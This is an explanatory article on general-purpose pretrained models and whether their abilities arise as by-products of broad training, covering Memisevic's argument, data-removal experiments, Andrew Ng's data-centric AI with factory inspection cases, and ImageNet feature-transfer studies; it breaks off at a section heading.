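# General-purpose pretrained models and the claim that their abilities emerge without task-specific training

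## Training a model with no particular use in view

A general-purpose pretrained model is a machine-learning model that developers train on a large and varied body of data, with no single application in mind, and then put to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, but developers also build similar models for images, video, speech and protein sequences. Nearly all are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, developers run it on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times.

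People train such models in the hope that widely useful abilities will form as a by-product. A network trained only to fill in missing words may turn out to be good at telling complaints from compliments. It is hard to establish whether an ability formed this way, because the answer depends on what the training data contained and how the ability was tested.

Pretraining is the first, broad round of training, whose result developers reuse for many tasks. The task used in pretraining is the source task, and the tasks that the learned abilities later serve are target tasks. The source task often has no use outside training. Google's language model BERT, for example, learned by guessing the missing word in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". Such training is self-supervised, meaning the correct answers come from the data itself, so it can use far more material than people could label. Bommasani,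 Hudson and colleagues (2021), in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the name "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others have to build on it.

Transfer is better performance or faster learning on a target task because of training on a source task. *Metaphors We Learn By* (Memisevic, 2022) explains it as parameter sharing. A network generalizes well to new cases when it has many training examples relative to the number of parameters it must learn. Each layer computes on the output of the layer below, and two tasks that look unrelated may still need similar lower layers. If the tasks share those layers, examples of one help train parameters that the other also uses, which has the same effect as adding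 data for the task that has little.

### Reading out an ability

Suppose a grower wants a phone app that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The grower has 300 photographs, each labelled ripe or unripe. A large network trained only on those would probably memorise them and fail on new photographs. So the grower starts from a network that somebody else has pretrained on a broad collection of pictures, and can choose how to use it.

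One option is to use frozen features, which means leaving the pretrained network unchanged. The network turns a photograph x into a long list of numbers, f(x), and the grower fits a small model on top. This model typically computes a weighted sum, w · f(x) + b, and classifies the tomato as ripe when the sum is above zero. The grower uses the 300 photographs only to fit the weights w and the constant b. Because a weighted sum can do very little by itself, a good score on new photographs means that f(x) already separated ripe from unripe tomatoes fairly well.

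In fine-tuning, the grower also continues to train the pretrained network's own parameters on the 300 photographs, so f itself changes. This can help when the frozen features miss something. It also makes a high score harder to interpret, since the score may now reflect what the network learned from the tomato photographs as much as what it learned in pretraining.

In zero-shot use, a model gets no labelled examples and no further training. For instance, a grower might show a tomato to a model that accepts both pictures and text, and type "Is this ripe?" A run of correct answers is the most direct sign that the model already had the ability. Wrong answers are hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the wording of the prompt may have failed to elicit it. Many testers therefore put a few solved examples into the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The parameters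 stay fixed, but this is no longer zero-shot use because the model has now seen examples of the task.

### Memisevic's two ways of using data

Memisevic wrote when a movement associated with the AI researcher Andrew Ng was urging developers to work on their data rather than their model designs. He takes the need for data as given and describes two very different ways of responding to it.

A team can pick an application, collect data for it and train a network to solve it. The grower, for example, would photograph tens of thousands of tomatoes. Memisevic argues that abilities learned this way tend to be "highly vertical and narrow", so every further application needs its own data pipeline and engineering. He thinks the variety of possible uses makes this worse. He calls applications "tail events", meaning that there are an enormous number of them, each with its own peculiarities, and a tomato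 classifier is no help with cherries. He connects this with the familiar difficulty of getting neural networks to behave sensibly on data unlike their training data. He reports no measurement of how narrow such networks are, however, and a firm with one valuable application might reasonably accept a narrow network.

The alternative keeps the deliberate production of data and changes its purpose. The team now aims at a generalist model whose internal representations will serve many possible uses within a broad domain. No single ability gets a dataset of its own. In Memisevic's words, this approach treats "any desired capabilities as emergent phenomena". He gives three examples:

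- networks that learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories, and that other researchers then reused as general extractors of visual features;
- his own group's "something-something" task, in which a network writes descriptions of what happens to objects in videos, so that low-level skills such as detecting and tracking objects may develop;
- language models that learn to predict text, for which he cites OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019.

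Many people now take "data generation" to mean producing synthetic data with a program, but Memisevic uses the phrase more widely, to include commissioning people to produce or label examples. ImageNet is one example. Bommasani and colleagues mention it among the datasets that well-resourced laboratories could afford to create through crowdsourcing, which means paying large numbers of people for small pieces of work. The phrase fits language models less well, because people wrote most of their training text for reasons of their own and developers gathered it afterwards.

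The word "desired" also matters, because developers can train a model with no particular use in view and still have a fairly good idea of what they hope to get. Memisevic's group wanted object tracking, though it never put tracking into the labels. He ends the essay by predicting that machine learning will become an "educational" practice, in which developers choose pretraining tasks for the skills a model may learn from them.

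### Why breadth should bring abilities with it

A skill that no label asks for needs some reason to appear. Memisevic sets out the usual reason in a footnote, in connection with self-supervised learning. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Some source tasks have an enormous variety of correct answers. A label from a list of a thousand categories is one choice among a thousand, whereas a task such as reconstructing an image has a combinatorial number of possible outputs.
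2. To do such a task perfectly, a model would have to know everything that shapes the answers. A perfect generator of natural images would need to know all about the physical processes that give rise to them, and would in effect be a perfect model of the world.
3. Whatever a target task in the same domain calls for is part of that knowledge.
4. Training moves the model towards better performance on the source task, and so towards what the target tasks need.

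On this reasoning, a model that understands pictures of tomatoes well enough can tell how ripe they are without being trained to. Memisevic accepts the argument "in principle" but cautions that the model and its training set may have to be extraordinarily large. He also points out that the data have to come from a small, structured subset of all possible data, such as natural images or human writing. Training on images of random pixels would be useless, however many there were.

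An imperfect model need not have learned everything a perfect model must know. A network can keep lowering its error for a long time by learning regularities that are of no use to anyone. Bommasani and colleagues raise this worry about models that work on raw, high-dimensional input, which may use their capacity on blades of grass, audio compression artefacts or the spelling of words. A network that fills in missing patches of market photographs might lower its error more by learning the wood grain of the crates than the colour of the fruit. If so, it would learn about ripeness late, or only if it were much bigger than any model yet built for the purpose.

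A broad source task also favours some uses over others. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the constraints in a self-supervised task partly build in the abilities that developers want later. One common method for images randomly alters a picture's colours and trains the network to give similar outputs for the altered versions. Its designers judged that such differences in colour rarely matter. For a grower who relies mostly on colour, a network pretrained this way could perform worse than a narrower one.

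The same report calls a training task "domain complete" if solving it requires abilities that are broadly useful for the tasks in its domain. Predicting the next word of a document is a hopeful example, because doing it well may require a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, whether a review is friendly, or how to translate a phrase. Learning to label reviews as positive or negative may teach a much narrower set of skills. Domain completeness is a goal, however, and Bommasani and colleagues admit that nobody can tell in advance which tasks have the property, or even how to assess the full breadth of what a model can do. The breadth argument is therefore a reason to expect broad abilities, but the evidence for them has to come from particular models.

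### Two meanings of "emergent"

Memisevic uses "emergent phenomena" to mean by-products, abilities that a model acquires although they were not the stated aim of training. Bommasani and colleagues define emergence more loosely, as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and describe it as growing steadily through the history of AI. The procedure for a task emerged from examples with machine learning, and the features that the procedure relies on emerged with deep networks. Whole functions emerged with foundation models, such as in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 displayed although nobody had specifically trained for it or expected it. Taken literally, this definition covers almost everything that a neural network learns, including the skill of a tomato classifier trained only on tomatoes, since no programmer wrote out its rules. The by-product sense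 is stricter, and Memisevic's contrast between the two uses of data depends on it.

Emergence also has a threshold sense, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, often with an apparent jump in between. This definition goes back to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who added that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. It is now the most used definition in the academic literature, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from how testers score the answers.

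The two meanings are independent, since an ability can form as a by-product and improve smoothly with size, while a skill that developers trained directly can still seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes threshold abilities as appearing suddenly whether or not anyone trained the models on them. It also lists rival definitions collected by Rogers and Luccioni, including "a property that a model exhibits despite not being explicitly trained for it" and, separately, sharpness and unpredictability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find both usages in the literature. Some papers mean sudden jumps in accuracy, and others mean abilities such as legal or analogical reasoning that nobody explicitly trained for. In their view, neither usage has much to do with emergence in the science of complex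 systems, which requires a new and more compact description of how the system behaves, and plainer words such as "learning" would usually do.

In-context learning shows how easily the meanings of "emergent" are confused. Bommasani and colleagues describe it both as an ability nobody trained for and as a result of scale, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. A chart of scores against model size is evidence only about the effect of scale, so judging whether the model was trained for the ability requires looking at the training data.

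### What to ask of each case

How strongly a case supports the by-product claim depends on three questions.

1. Was data for the task really absent from training?
2. What would a model trained only on the task have scored?
3. How much task data did the read-out need?

The claim that a model saw no data for a task is hard to check, since a large body of text contains a little of everything. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model could produce some basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts that the English pages contained scraps of French, such as a quoted remark in the middle of an English sentence, and these were apparently enough.

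In a data removal test, researchers retrain a model without the data that resemble the target task and see whether the ability still forms. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with models that learn chess by predicting the moves of recorded games. They trained some models only on games without checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer at once. They then showed these models the first check of a new game. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the human player's move first in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models with the full training. A harder test used pairs of positions and two moves, each legal in only one of the positions. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 per cent of pairs at the smallest size and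 78 per cent at the largest, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the fully trained models.

So much of the skill, but not all of it, came from training on the rest of chess. The gap is clearest in another set of models, which had the replies to check in their input but were not trained to predict them. One of these still gave about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 per cent for the fully trained model.

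Rathi and Radford found much less transfer to medicine. They filtered medical content out of web text, word fragment by word fragment, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. The largest scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model could match its error on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. This is compatible with the chess finding, because sensible replies to a check have much in common with other sensible moves, whereas text about other subjects doesn't reveal which drug treats which disease. Abilities probably emerge as by-products more often when the target task recombines things that the training task already requires.

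One can also remove data by date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931, and therefore on no computer code. The researchers gave models of this kind sample Python functions in the prompt and a hundred attempts at each of a series of programming problems. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the samples. In one, the model changed a plus to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. This result is modest, though it is hard to see how text from before 1931 could have taught it directly. Removal by date is also imperfect. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the model had still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

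Outsiders can rarely run such a test on commercial models, so they have to rely on competing accounts of whether task-specific training was absent. In 2026 Anthropic attributed the cybersecurity skill of Claude Mythos Preview directly to the model's broader ability with code, which is the current form of the by-product claim. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that explicit reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, did more for the skill than any advance in pretraining, which would mean the skill is not a by-product.

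Even when task data were absent from pretraining, a score means little without a baseline. If frozen features get 90 per cent of the grower's tomatoes right, but a network trained from scratch on the same 300 photographs gets 88, pretraining has contributed almost nothing. Marosi and Antal compared learning speeds in this way, using chess models that had received no training on replies to check. Once that training was switched on, the most advanced of these models needed less than 1 per cent of the data that a fresh model of the same size needed to reach a fixed level of skill, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting the warm-up steps before the switch.

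They then ruled out the possibility that a pretrained network simply learns anything faster. They invented a false rule that scrambled the correct replies according to a fixed scheme. A model without pretraining learned the false rule as easily as the true one. The pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, so much of their advantage came from what they had learned about actual chess.

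Testers should count the data used in the read-out for a similar reason. Bommasani and colleagues, following work by Ethan Perez and others, argue that the count should include all data used to adapt a model, including data used to choose the method. A grower who tries twenty wordings of "Is this ripe?" on the 300 labelled photographs and keeps the best one has used the labels, so the result is not truly zero-shot.

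Very small amounts of task-specific training can matter. Marosi and Antal also trained models on a text notation for molecules, in which a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had not been trained on those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004 where it belonged. After just two parameter updates with that training switched on, the probability was 0.36. A tester would have concluded that pretraining had taught the model nothing about closing rings if they had looked only before those updates, and might have given pretraining all the credit if they had looked only afterwards.

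## One dataset and one model for each application

Memisevic describes application-specific training mainly to argue against it. Its best-known advocate is Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and later founded Landing AI, which sells inspection software to factories. On 24 March 2021, Ng began a campaign for what he calls data-centric AI with a streamed talk, "MLOps: From Model-centric to Data-centric AI". MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the work of building and maintaining machine-learning systems.

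*Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (Ng, 2021), a letter he published the same day, describes AI systems as code plus data. For decades researchers had competed on shared benchmark datasets, so they held the data fixed and improved the code. Ng thought that many practical teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, would get further by holding the code fixed and improving the data.

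### The steel sheets

Ng's main example was a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 types of defect in photographs of its sheets. According to *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* (2023), he asked the audience whether to improve the code or the data, and about 80 per cent of roughly 2,000 voters chose the data.

Ng (2021) retold the story in round numbers that October, in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*. The plant's system was 76 per cent accurate and the goal was 90. A few teams spent months trying other network designs and training settings, and gained nothing. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data for about two weeks and passed 90 per cent. Dovidavicius (2022), in *Data-Centric AI*, gives the more exact figures from the March talk. The baseline was 76.2 per cent, the model work added nothing, and the data work added 16.9 points, bringing accuracy to 93.1 per cent. 1cademy's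 *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), a study note written about two weeks after the talk, lists the same two gains.

Landing AI's own case study, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), also reports 93 per cent for the new model, and 70 to 80 per cent for the old one, which did worse than the plant's human inspectors. The accounts agree, but they all go back to Ng and his company, which sells tools for this kind of work.

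Ng attributes part of the gain to fixing inconsistent labels. About 30 of the plant's 10,000 images showed specks of lubricant, and two labellers had drawn the boxes around the specks differently. Both methods were reasonable, but the inconsistency made it harder to train the network. Correcting 30 images can hardly account for 16.9 points. Even if the accuracy figure gives all 39 defect types equal weight, getting one type completely right adds at most 2.6 points, so the engineer presumably fixed many other problems too.

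Some of the gain may also come from relabelling the test images. If their labels contradict one another, no model can match them all, and making them consistent raises measured accuracy even when the model has not changed. Landing AI does not report whether its team relabelled the test images.

The order of the work matters too. Changing the model did not help while the labels were inconsistent, but the same changes might have helped once the labels were fixed. MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from a course on the subject, recommends training a baseline model, using it to improve the dataset, and then trying different models. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* also argues for working on both the data and the model, because isolated success stories cannot prove either approach superior.

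### The working loop

Ng's method is a cycle:

1. **Fix the model.** The team takes a standard network, often a free download, and trains it on whatever labelled images it has.
2. **Find the errors.** The team breaks the mistakes down by type. Suppose the network copes with most defects but does badly on scratches. The next round of work then goes into scratches.
3. **Make the labels consistent.** Two people label the same images independently. They may disagree about whether a mark is a chip or a scratch, or whether two neighbouring chips need one box or two. Ng doesn't settle this by majority vote. He has the labellers agree on a rule, write it into an illustrated "defect book" that includes borderline cases, and relabel. In his experience almost any standard is better than none.
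4. **Deal with bad images.** The team discards blurred pictures, or refocuses the camera.
5. **Collect examples of the failing cases.** In a speech-recognition project that Ng described to Strickland, in *Andrew Ng* (2022), an interview for *IEEE Spectrum*, the system did badly when there was car noise in the background. He collected more recordings with car noise, which was much cheaper than collecting more of everything.
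6. **Retrain and return to step 2.** The cycle continues after the system goes into use.

Most of the work is labelling the data. In the steel project, Landing AI's team spent less than 10 per cent of its time on the model. The defect book let temporary workers do much of the labelling while the plant's experts reviewed their work.

### How inconsistent labels limit a small dataset

Ng's *Data-Centric AI Development* illustrates the value of consistency with scratches that count as defects only above a certain length. To use invented numbers, suppose a drug maker's pills have scratches spread evenly between 0 and 5 mm in length, and the firm wants to reject any pill whose scratch is longer than 2.5 mm. The model has to learn a single number, the cut-off, from 50 labelled photographs.

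If the labels are consistent, the model can place the cut-off halfway between the longest scratch marked acceptable and the shortest marked defective. With 50 photographs, neighbouring scratches differ by about 0.1 mm, so the cut-off will be wrong by 0.05 mm on average, and the model will misjudge about 1 per cent of pills. With 200, it will misjudge about 0.25 per cent.

Now suppose two people split the labelling at random, and one rejects scratches above 2 mm while the other rejects those above 3 mm. About ten of the 50 photographs show scratches between 2 and 3 mm, and their labels depend only on who labelled them. Any cut-off in that range contradicts about half of those ten labels. Which cut-off has the fewest contradictions is a matter of chance, and a model that picks it will typically be about 0.3 mm from the intended line and misjudge about 6 per cent of pills. Ten thousand photographs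 labelled the same way would barely help, because the firm's intended cut-off still couldn't be worked out from the labels. If the same two people also label the test set, even a model with the intended cut-off will score only about 90 per cent.

Other labelling errors average out with more data, though perhaps slowly, if they are random and labellers are usually right. Ng cites results from learning theory in which, with consistent labels, the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With noisy labels, it in some cases falls only in proportion to 1/√m. In those cases, quadrupling the data halves the error instead of cutting it to a quarter.

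According to Landing AI's *From Big Data to Good Data* (2022), a manufacturer needs 1.88 times as much data for the same accuracy if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, and 8.4 times as much if 30 per cent are wrong. Landing AI gives no derivation beyond "AI theory", but both figures equal 1/(1 − H(p)), where p is the share of wrong labels and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In information theory, 1 − H(p) is the information left in each yes-or-no label when a fraction p of the labels are flipped at random. The figures therefore describe an idealised case with two classes and purely random errors, and are of little use for estimating the effect of wrong labels when there are 39 classes and labellers follow different rules.

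Making labels consistent also uses up the labelling budget. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) point out in *Clean or Annotate* that a team collecting several labels per example can label substantially fewer examples. Other researchers spend the whole budget on new examples and then use an algorithm to clean up the noisy labels. Ng accepts that a team with a million images may manage with noisy labels.

### What a factory gets for its trouble

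Few manufacturers have a million images. Fortune (2021) reported that when Ng asked the audience at a manufacturing conference how much data their systems used, most said about 50 images or fewer. Well-run factories produce few defective parts, so they have few defects to photograph. Ng's method makes the most of these small datasets. It also gives control to people who know the product, such as a quality engineer who can decide what counts as a scratch but could not redesign a neural network.

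Success at a single task is also easy to measure. *Super-Human Quality Control*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a system for a maker of refrigeration compressors. Inspectors fill each compressor with air, put it under water and watch for bubbles. Landing AI trained a model to detect the bubbles and tested it after two months of refinement. In 50,000 cases where the system was confident, it disagreed with human experts five times and was right in four of them. It passed another 3 per cent of cases to people. The test could not reveal leaks that both the system and the experts missed, but few general models come with evidence this specific about their performance on a practical task.

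This is the best reply to the criticism that such networks are narrow. The compressor maker needs a network that detects leaks reliably. A network that can also recognise a scratched pill is more useful to the maker only if that breadth makes leak detection more reliable or cheaper to build.

### Ten thousand factories

Memisevic's objection is about the number of applications, and Ng largely agrees with him on that point. In Landing AI's *How Data-Centric AI Bolsters Deep Learning for the Small-Data Masses*, Ng describes a long tail of projects worth $1 million to $5 million that each need their own system, because a network trained on pills is no use for semiconductor wafers. He told Strickland that 10,000 manufacturers might need 10,000 custom models, and that Landing AI could not hire 10,000 specialists to build them.

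Ng's solution is to share the software and leave the data to the customers. This answers the engineering part of the objection, since a factory no longer needs its own training code. But each factory still has to photograph its products, define its defects, label the images and watch for changes. A project worth a million dollars can pay for that work, but many possible uses are worth far less, including that of the grower with 300 photographs of tomatoes. When Ng spoke to MIT Sloan, he said he saw no widespread use of AI in healthcare or manufacturing, and blamed this partly on the ad hoc way people prepared their data.

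Memisevic also connects narrow training with failure on unfamiliar data. Factories can reduce such failures because they control much of what the camera sees. The compressor team put QR codes on the corners of the water tank so that one model could detect bad camera framing, and lit the tank so that another could detect murky water. An off-site expert reviewed every disagreement between the model and the inspectors, and the system retrained the model weekly. Ng told Strickland that some production lines have run for 20 years with few changes, while others change enough that their models need regular retraining.

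These measures work less well where nobody controls the conditions, as in an orchard. Even a steady production line can produce a defect unlike any in the defect book. The objection is therefore weak for stable, valuable tasks and much stronger for other tasks.

### The general model underneath

Strickland asked Ng whether training on 50 images really meant fine-tuning an existing model. Ng said that Landing AI often starts from its own pretrained version of RetinaNet, a network for detecting objects in images. He called the pretraining "a small piece of the puzzle" compared with choosing and labelling the images, but gave no results for a model trained on the same 50 images without pretraining.

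Ng later gave pretraining more credit. In *Building AI Systems No Longer Requires Much Data*, he argues that a handful of labelled examples is enough because of large pretrained models, and mentions that Landing AI's customers had worked this way for years. He makes an exception for tables of business data, which differ too much between companies. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because anyone can download a pretrained network. Pretraining may therefore explain little of the difference between a good inspection project and a bad one, even if neither would work without it.

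In practice, Memisevic's two ways of using data are often two stages of one project. The model learns general visual features from broad training, then learns what counts as a defect from the factory's data. Pretraining cannot teach it whether this manufacturer considers a 2.6 mm scratch a defect, because the manufacturer has to decide that.

Newer general models let the manufacturer describe each class in words. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) tested two of them, Jev and Clef-Flash, on classifying manufactured parts from such descriptions. A generic description defined a defective part as one with at least one visible defect or anomaly. An AI agent then rewrote the descriptions to fit each application more precisely. Accuracy rose significantly in six of the eight combinations of model and application, and by 53 percentage points in the best case, Clef-Flash on pipe staples. In effect, the defect book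 became part of the model's input. Checking whether a new description is better than the last still requires labelled images.

Ré and Arora, in *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era* (October 2022), expected a shift of this kind. They argue that as a technology matures, everyone can get similar models, so the advantage goes to whoever has the best data. They had seen this happen with ordinary deep learning in the 2010s and thought foundation models were going the same way. On this view, data work continues with general models, but some of it moves into choosing their training data and some into prompts. Ré and Arora predict that smarter data collection will produce smaller and better models. By combining the answers to many imperfect prompts, their group got an open model to beat an OpenAI model 30 times its size on standard benchmarks.

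Ré and Arora also expect application-specific datasets to survive. People would explore an idea with a general model, and once they knew what they wanted, they would correct and combine the outputs of such models to train a smaller, faster model for that application. Ré and Arora call much of this conjecture, and a company that sells tools for such work grew out of their Snorkel project. They worry less than Ng about noisy labels, which they think models can learn a lot from if developers handle the noise properly. Under their plan, the tomato grower would use a general model to sort the 300 photographs, then correct its mistakes and train a small network for the phone on the result.

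## ImageNet classifiers as general feature extractors

Largely because of the ImageNet competition, Ng could treat a pretrained network as something anyone can download. The competition's 2012 training set held 1,281,167 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won that year with an eight-layer neural network, now known as AlexNet. Few people needed to sort pictures into exactly those categories, many of which are dog breeds, but within about a year researchers were using such networks for other tasks.

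Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and then froze it. They ignored the final layer, which outputs the 1,000 category scores, and used the activations of a layer below it as features. For each new task, they trained only a linear classifier on these features. On Caltech-101, which has 101 object categories, the classifier reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with 30 training pictures per category. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed image feature, had reached 84.3. With one training picture per category, accuracy was still 33 per cent. The features also worked for scenes, although ImageNet's labels mostly name objects. Accuracy on 397 kinds of scene, such as diners and mosques, was 40.9 per cent, against 38.0 for the previous best.

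Some of this success came from the network's architecture rather than its ImageNet training. Donahue and colleagues report in a footnote that the same network with random, untrained parameters produced features about as good as the traditional hand-designed ones.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of tasks, chosen to be progressively less like ImageNet classification. They used OverFeat, a similar network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and released. OverFeat turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and they fitted a linear classifier to these. The table compares their scores with the best earlier methods that did not use neural networks.

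| Task | Best earlier method | Frozen features | Frozen features, extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 classes | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes, 67 classes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The unmodified features performed worse than earlier systems on three of the four tasks. They performed better on all four once the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. This still took far less work than the earlier systems, one of which took weeks to select and train its detectors.

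Neither team showed that data for the target tasks was absent from pretraining. Razavian and colleagues admit that ImageNet more or less contains the 20 object classes in the first row. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) point out in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that ImageNet has 59 classes of birds, so the birds are not entirely new either. Scenes are better evidence for the by-product claim, though learning to recognise stoves and sinks partly prepares a network to recognise kitchens.

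### Why early layers can be shared

Memisevic explains transfer by the sharing of lower layers, and in image networks researchers can inspect what those layers compute. When a network trains on natural photographs, its first layer nearly always learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of a particular angle and width, and detectors for patches of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observe in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that this happens with many datasets and training tasks, including tasks without labels. It is so common that researchers who get anything else suspect a software bug. Edges and colours occur in every photograph, so detecting them is useful for almost any task involving photographs.

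The last layer, by contrast, has one output for each training category, so it is specific to the training task. To find where the general layers end, Yosinski and colleagues divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for B.

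Copying one or two layers from the network trained on A barely reduced accuracy on B. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it clearly more. Specialisation to A explained only part of this loss. In a control experiment, the lower layers of a network trained on B were frozen, and new upper layers were trained on B again. Accuracy still fell when the split came in the middle of the network, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training and the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. This effect explains most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features that suited A's classes better than B's.

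Dividing the ImageNet classes at random produces two quite similar halves, each with six or seven members of the cat family. Transfer was worse when one half contained man-made things and the other natural things. With that split, according to Kornblith and colleagues, only the first layer could stay frozen without hurting performance.

Letting the copied layers continue to learn removed the performance losses. These fine-tuned networks also beat networks trained only on B by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Extra training on B alone did not produce this gain, so it came from the earlier training on A. The gain remained after 450,000 further training steps.

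### Counting parameters

Reusing a network also leaves much less to learn. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network from 2015, has about 25 million parameters and turns each picture into 2,048 numbers just before its final layer. Suppose someone wants to sort pictures into 10 new classes. A linear layer needs one weight per number for each class, plus one constant per class:

2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 parameters

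That is about 1/1,200 of the network. The tomato grower only has to separate ripe from unripe, which takes 2,048 weights and one constant. By Memisevic's argument about examples and parameters, having so few parameters to learn greatly helps someone with 300 photographs.

Parameter counts alone do not predict how well a deep network will do on new data. Even the grower's 2,049 parameters outnumber the photographs almost seven to one. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, with millions of parameters, on a flower dataset with 2,040 training pictures. This worked substantially better than a linear classifier on frozen features, although the parameter count alone would suggest it should fail badly. The parameters' starting values matter as well as their number, and fine-tuning starts from a network that already computes something useful.

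Even when the features are frozen, the read-out can be large enough to learn a good deal by itself. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes an X-ray classifier that reduces 4,096 frozen features to 512 numbers before assigning labels. Those 4,096 × 512 connections account for nearly all of its 2.1 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as in the ten-class example.

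### Taking parts of ImageNet away

By 2016 researchers took it for granted that ImageNet features were good but disagreed about why. Some credited the 1.2 million pictures, some the 1,000 classes, and others the fine distinctions between similar classes, which supposedly made the training task harder. *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) tested these explanations by retraining AlexNet on altered versions of the pretraining data.

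Their main target task was object detection on the PASCAL VOC dataset, in which the network has to draw a box around every object from 20 classes and name its class. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. They also tested scene classification, scored by accuracy. In every case they fine-tuned the network on the target dataset.

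| Pretraining data | Detection | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| The same pictures, 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| Half the pictures, 1,000 classes | 57.0 | |
| A quarter of the pictures, 1,000 classes | 54.6 | |
| ImageNet without PASCAL's classes (771 left) | 57.8 | |
| Places, a dataset of scenes | 53.8 | |
| None (random initialization) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

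Pretraining added 17 points to the detection score. Pretraining with only 127 broad labels still added 14.2 points, or 84 per cent of that gain, and pretraining with half the images added 92 per cent of it. Halving the images hurt performance on ImageNet considerably more, so a better ImageNet score brought only small gains on the target tasks.

For a fixed number of pictures, it made little difference whether there were more classes or more pictures per class. With 500,000 pictures, 500 classes of 1,000 pictures gave a detection score of 57.1, and 1,000 classes of 500 pictures gave 57.0. For scene recognition and a third task, recognising human actions, merging some classes to leave 918 or 753 gave slightly better results than the full 1,000. Finer labels may still help when the network has to learn something new to predict them, as it might with video captions.

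Training on the broad labels evidently also taught the network many of the differences between narrower classes. Huh and colleagues took the network trained on 127 classes and tested whether pictures of the same narrow class, such as macaques, lay close together in its features. The training labels did not separate macaques from other monkeys, yet identifying narrow classes by their nearest neighbours was only about 15 per cent less accurate than with a network trained on the narrow labels.

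In a data removal test, the team removed PASCAL's 20 classes from ImageNet's training data. This meant dropping 229 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because several PASCAL classes correspond to more than one ImageNet class. The detection score fell from 58.3 to 57.8. A network can therefore learn features that are good for detecting a class without training on labelled pictures of that class. This is closer to what Marosi and Antal found for chess than to what Rathi and Radford found for medicine.

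The test has two weaknesses. First, removing a labelled class does not remove every picture of the objects in it. "Person" is one of PASCAL's classes, and Huh and colleagues mention that people appear in ImageNet's pictures of clothing. Second, the network still trained on PASCAL's classes during fine-tuning, which used several thousand labelled PASCAL pictures. The features remained useful after the classes were removed, but the ability to detect the objects still depended on target data. Huh and colleagues suggest that a harder test would use far less fine-tuning, or none. They also caution that they tried only AlexNet and that PASCAL and the scene dataset may resemble ImageNet too closely.

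Training on a wider range of images did not always help. In another experiment, they divided ImageNet into mostly living things and mostly inanimate ones. They trained one network on everything, then refitted its last layer for one of the halves. It did worse on that half than a network trained on that half alone.

### Training from scratch for longer

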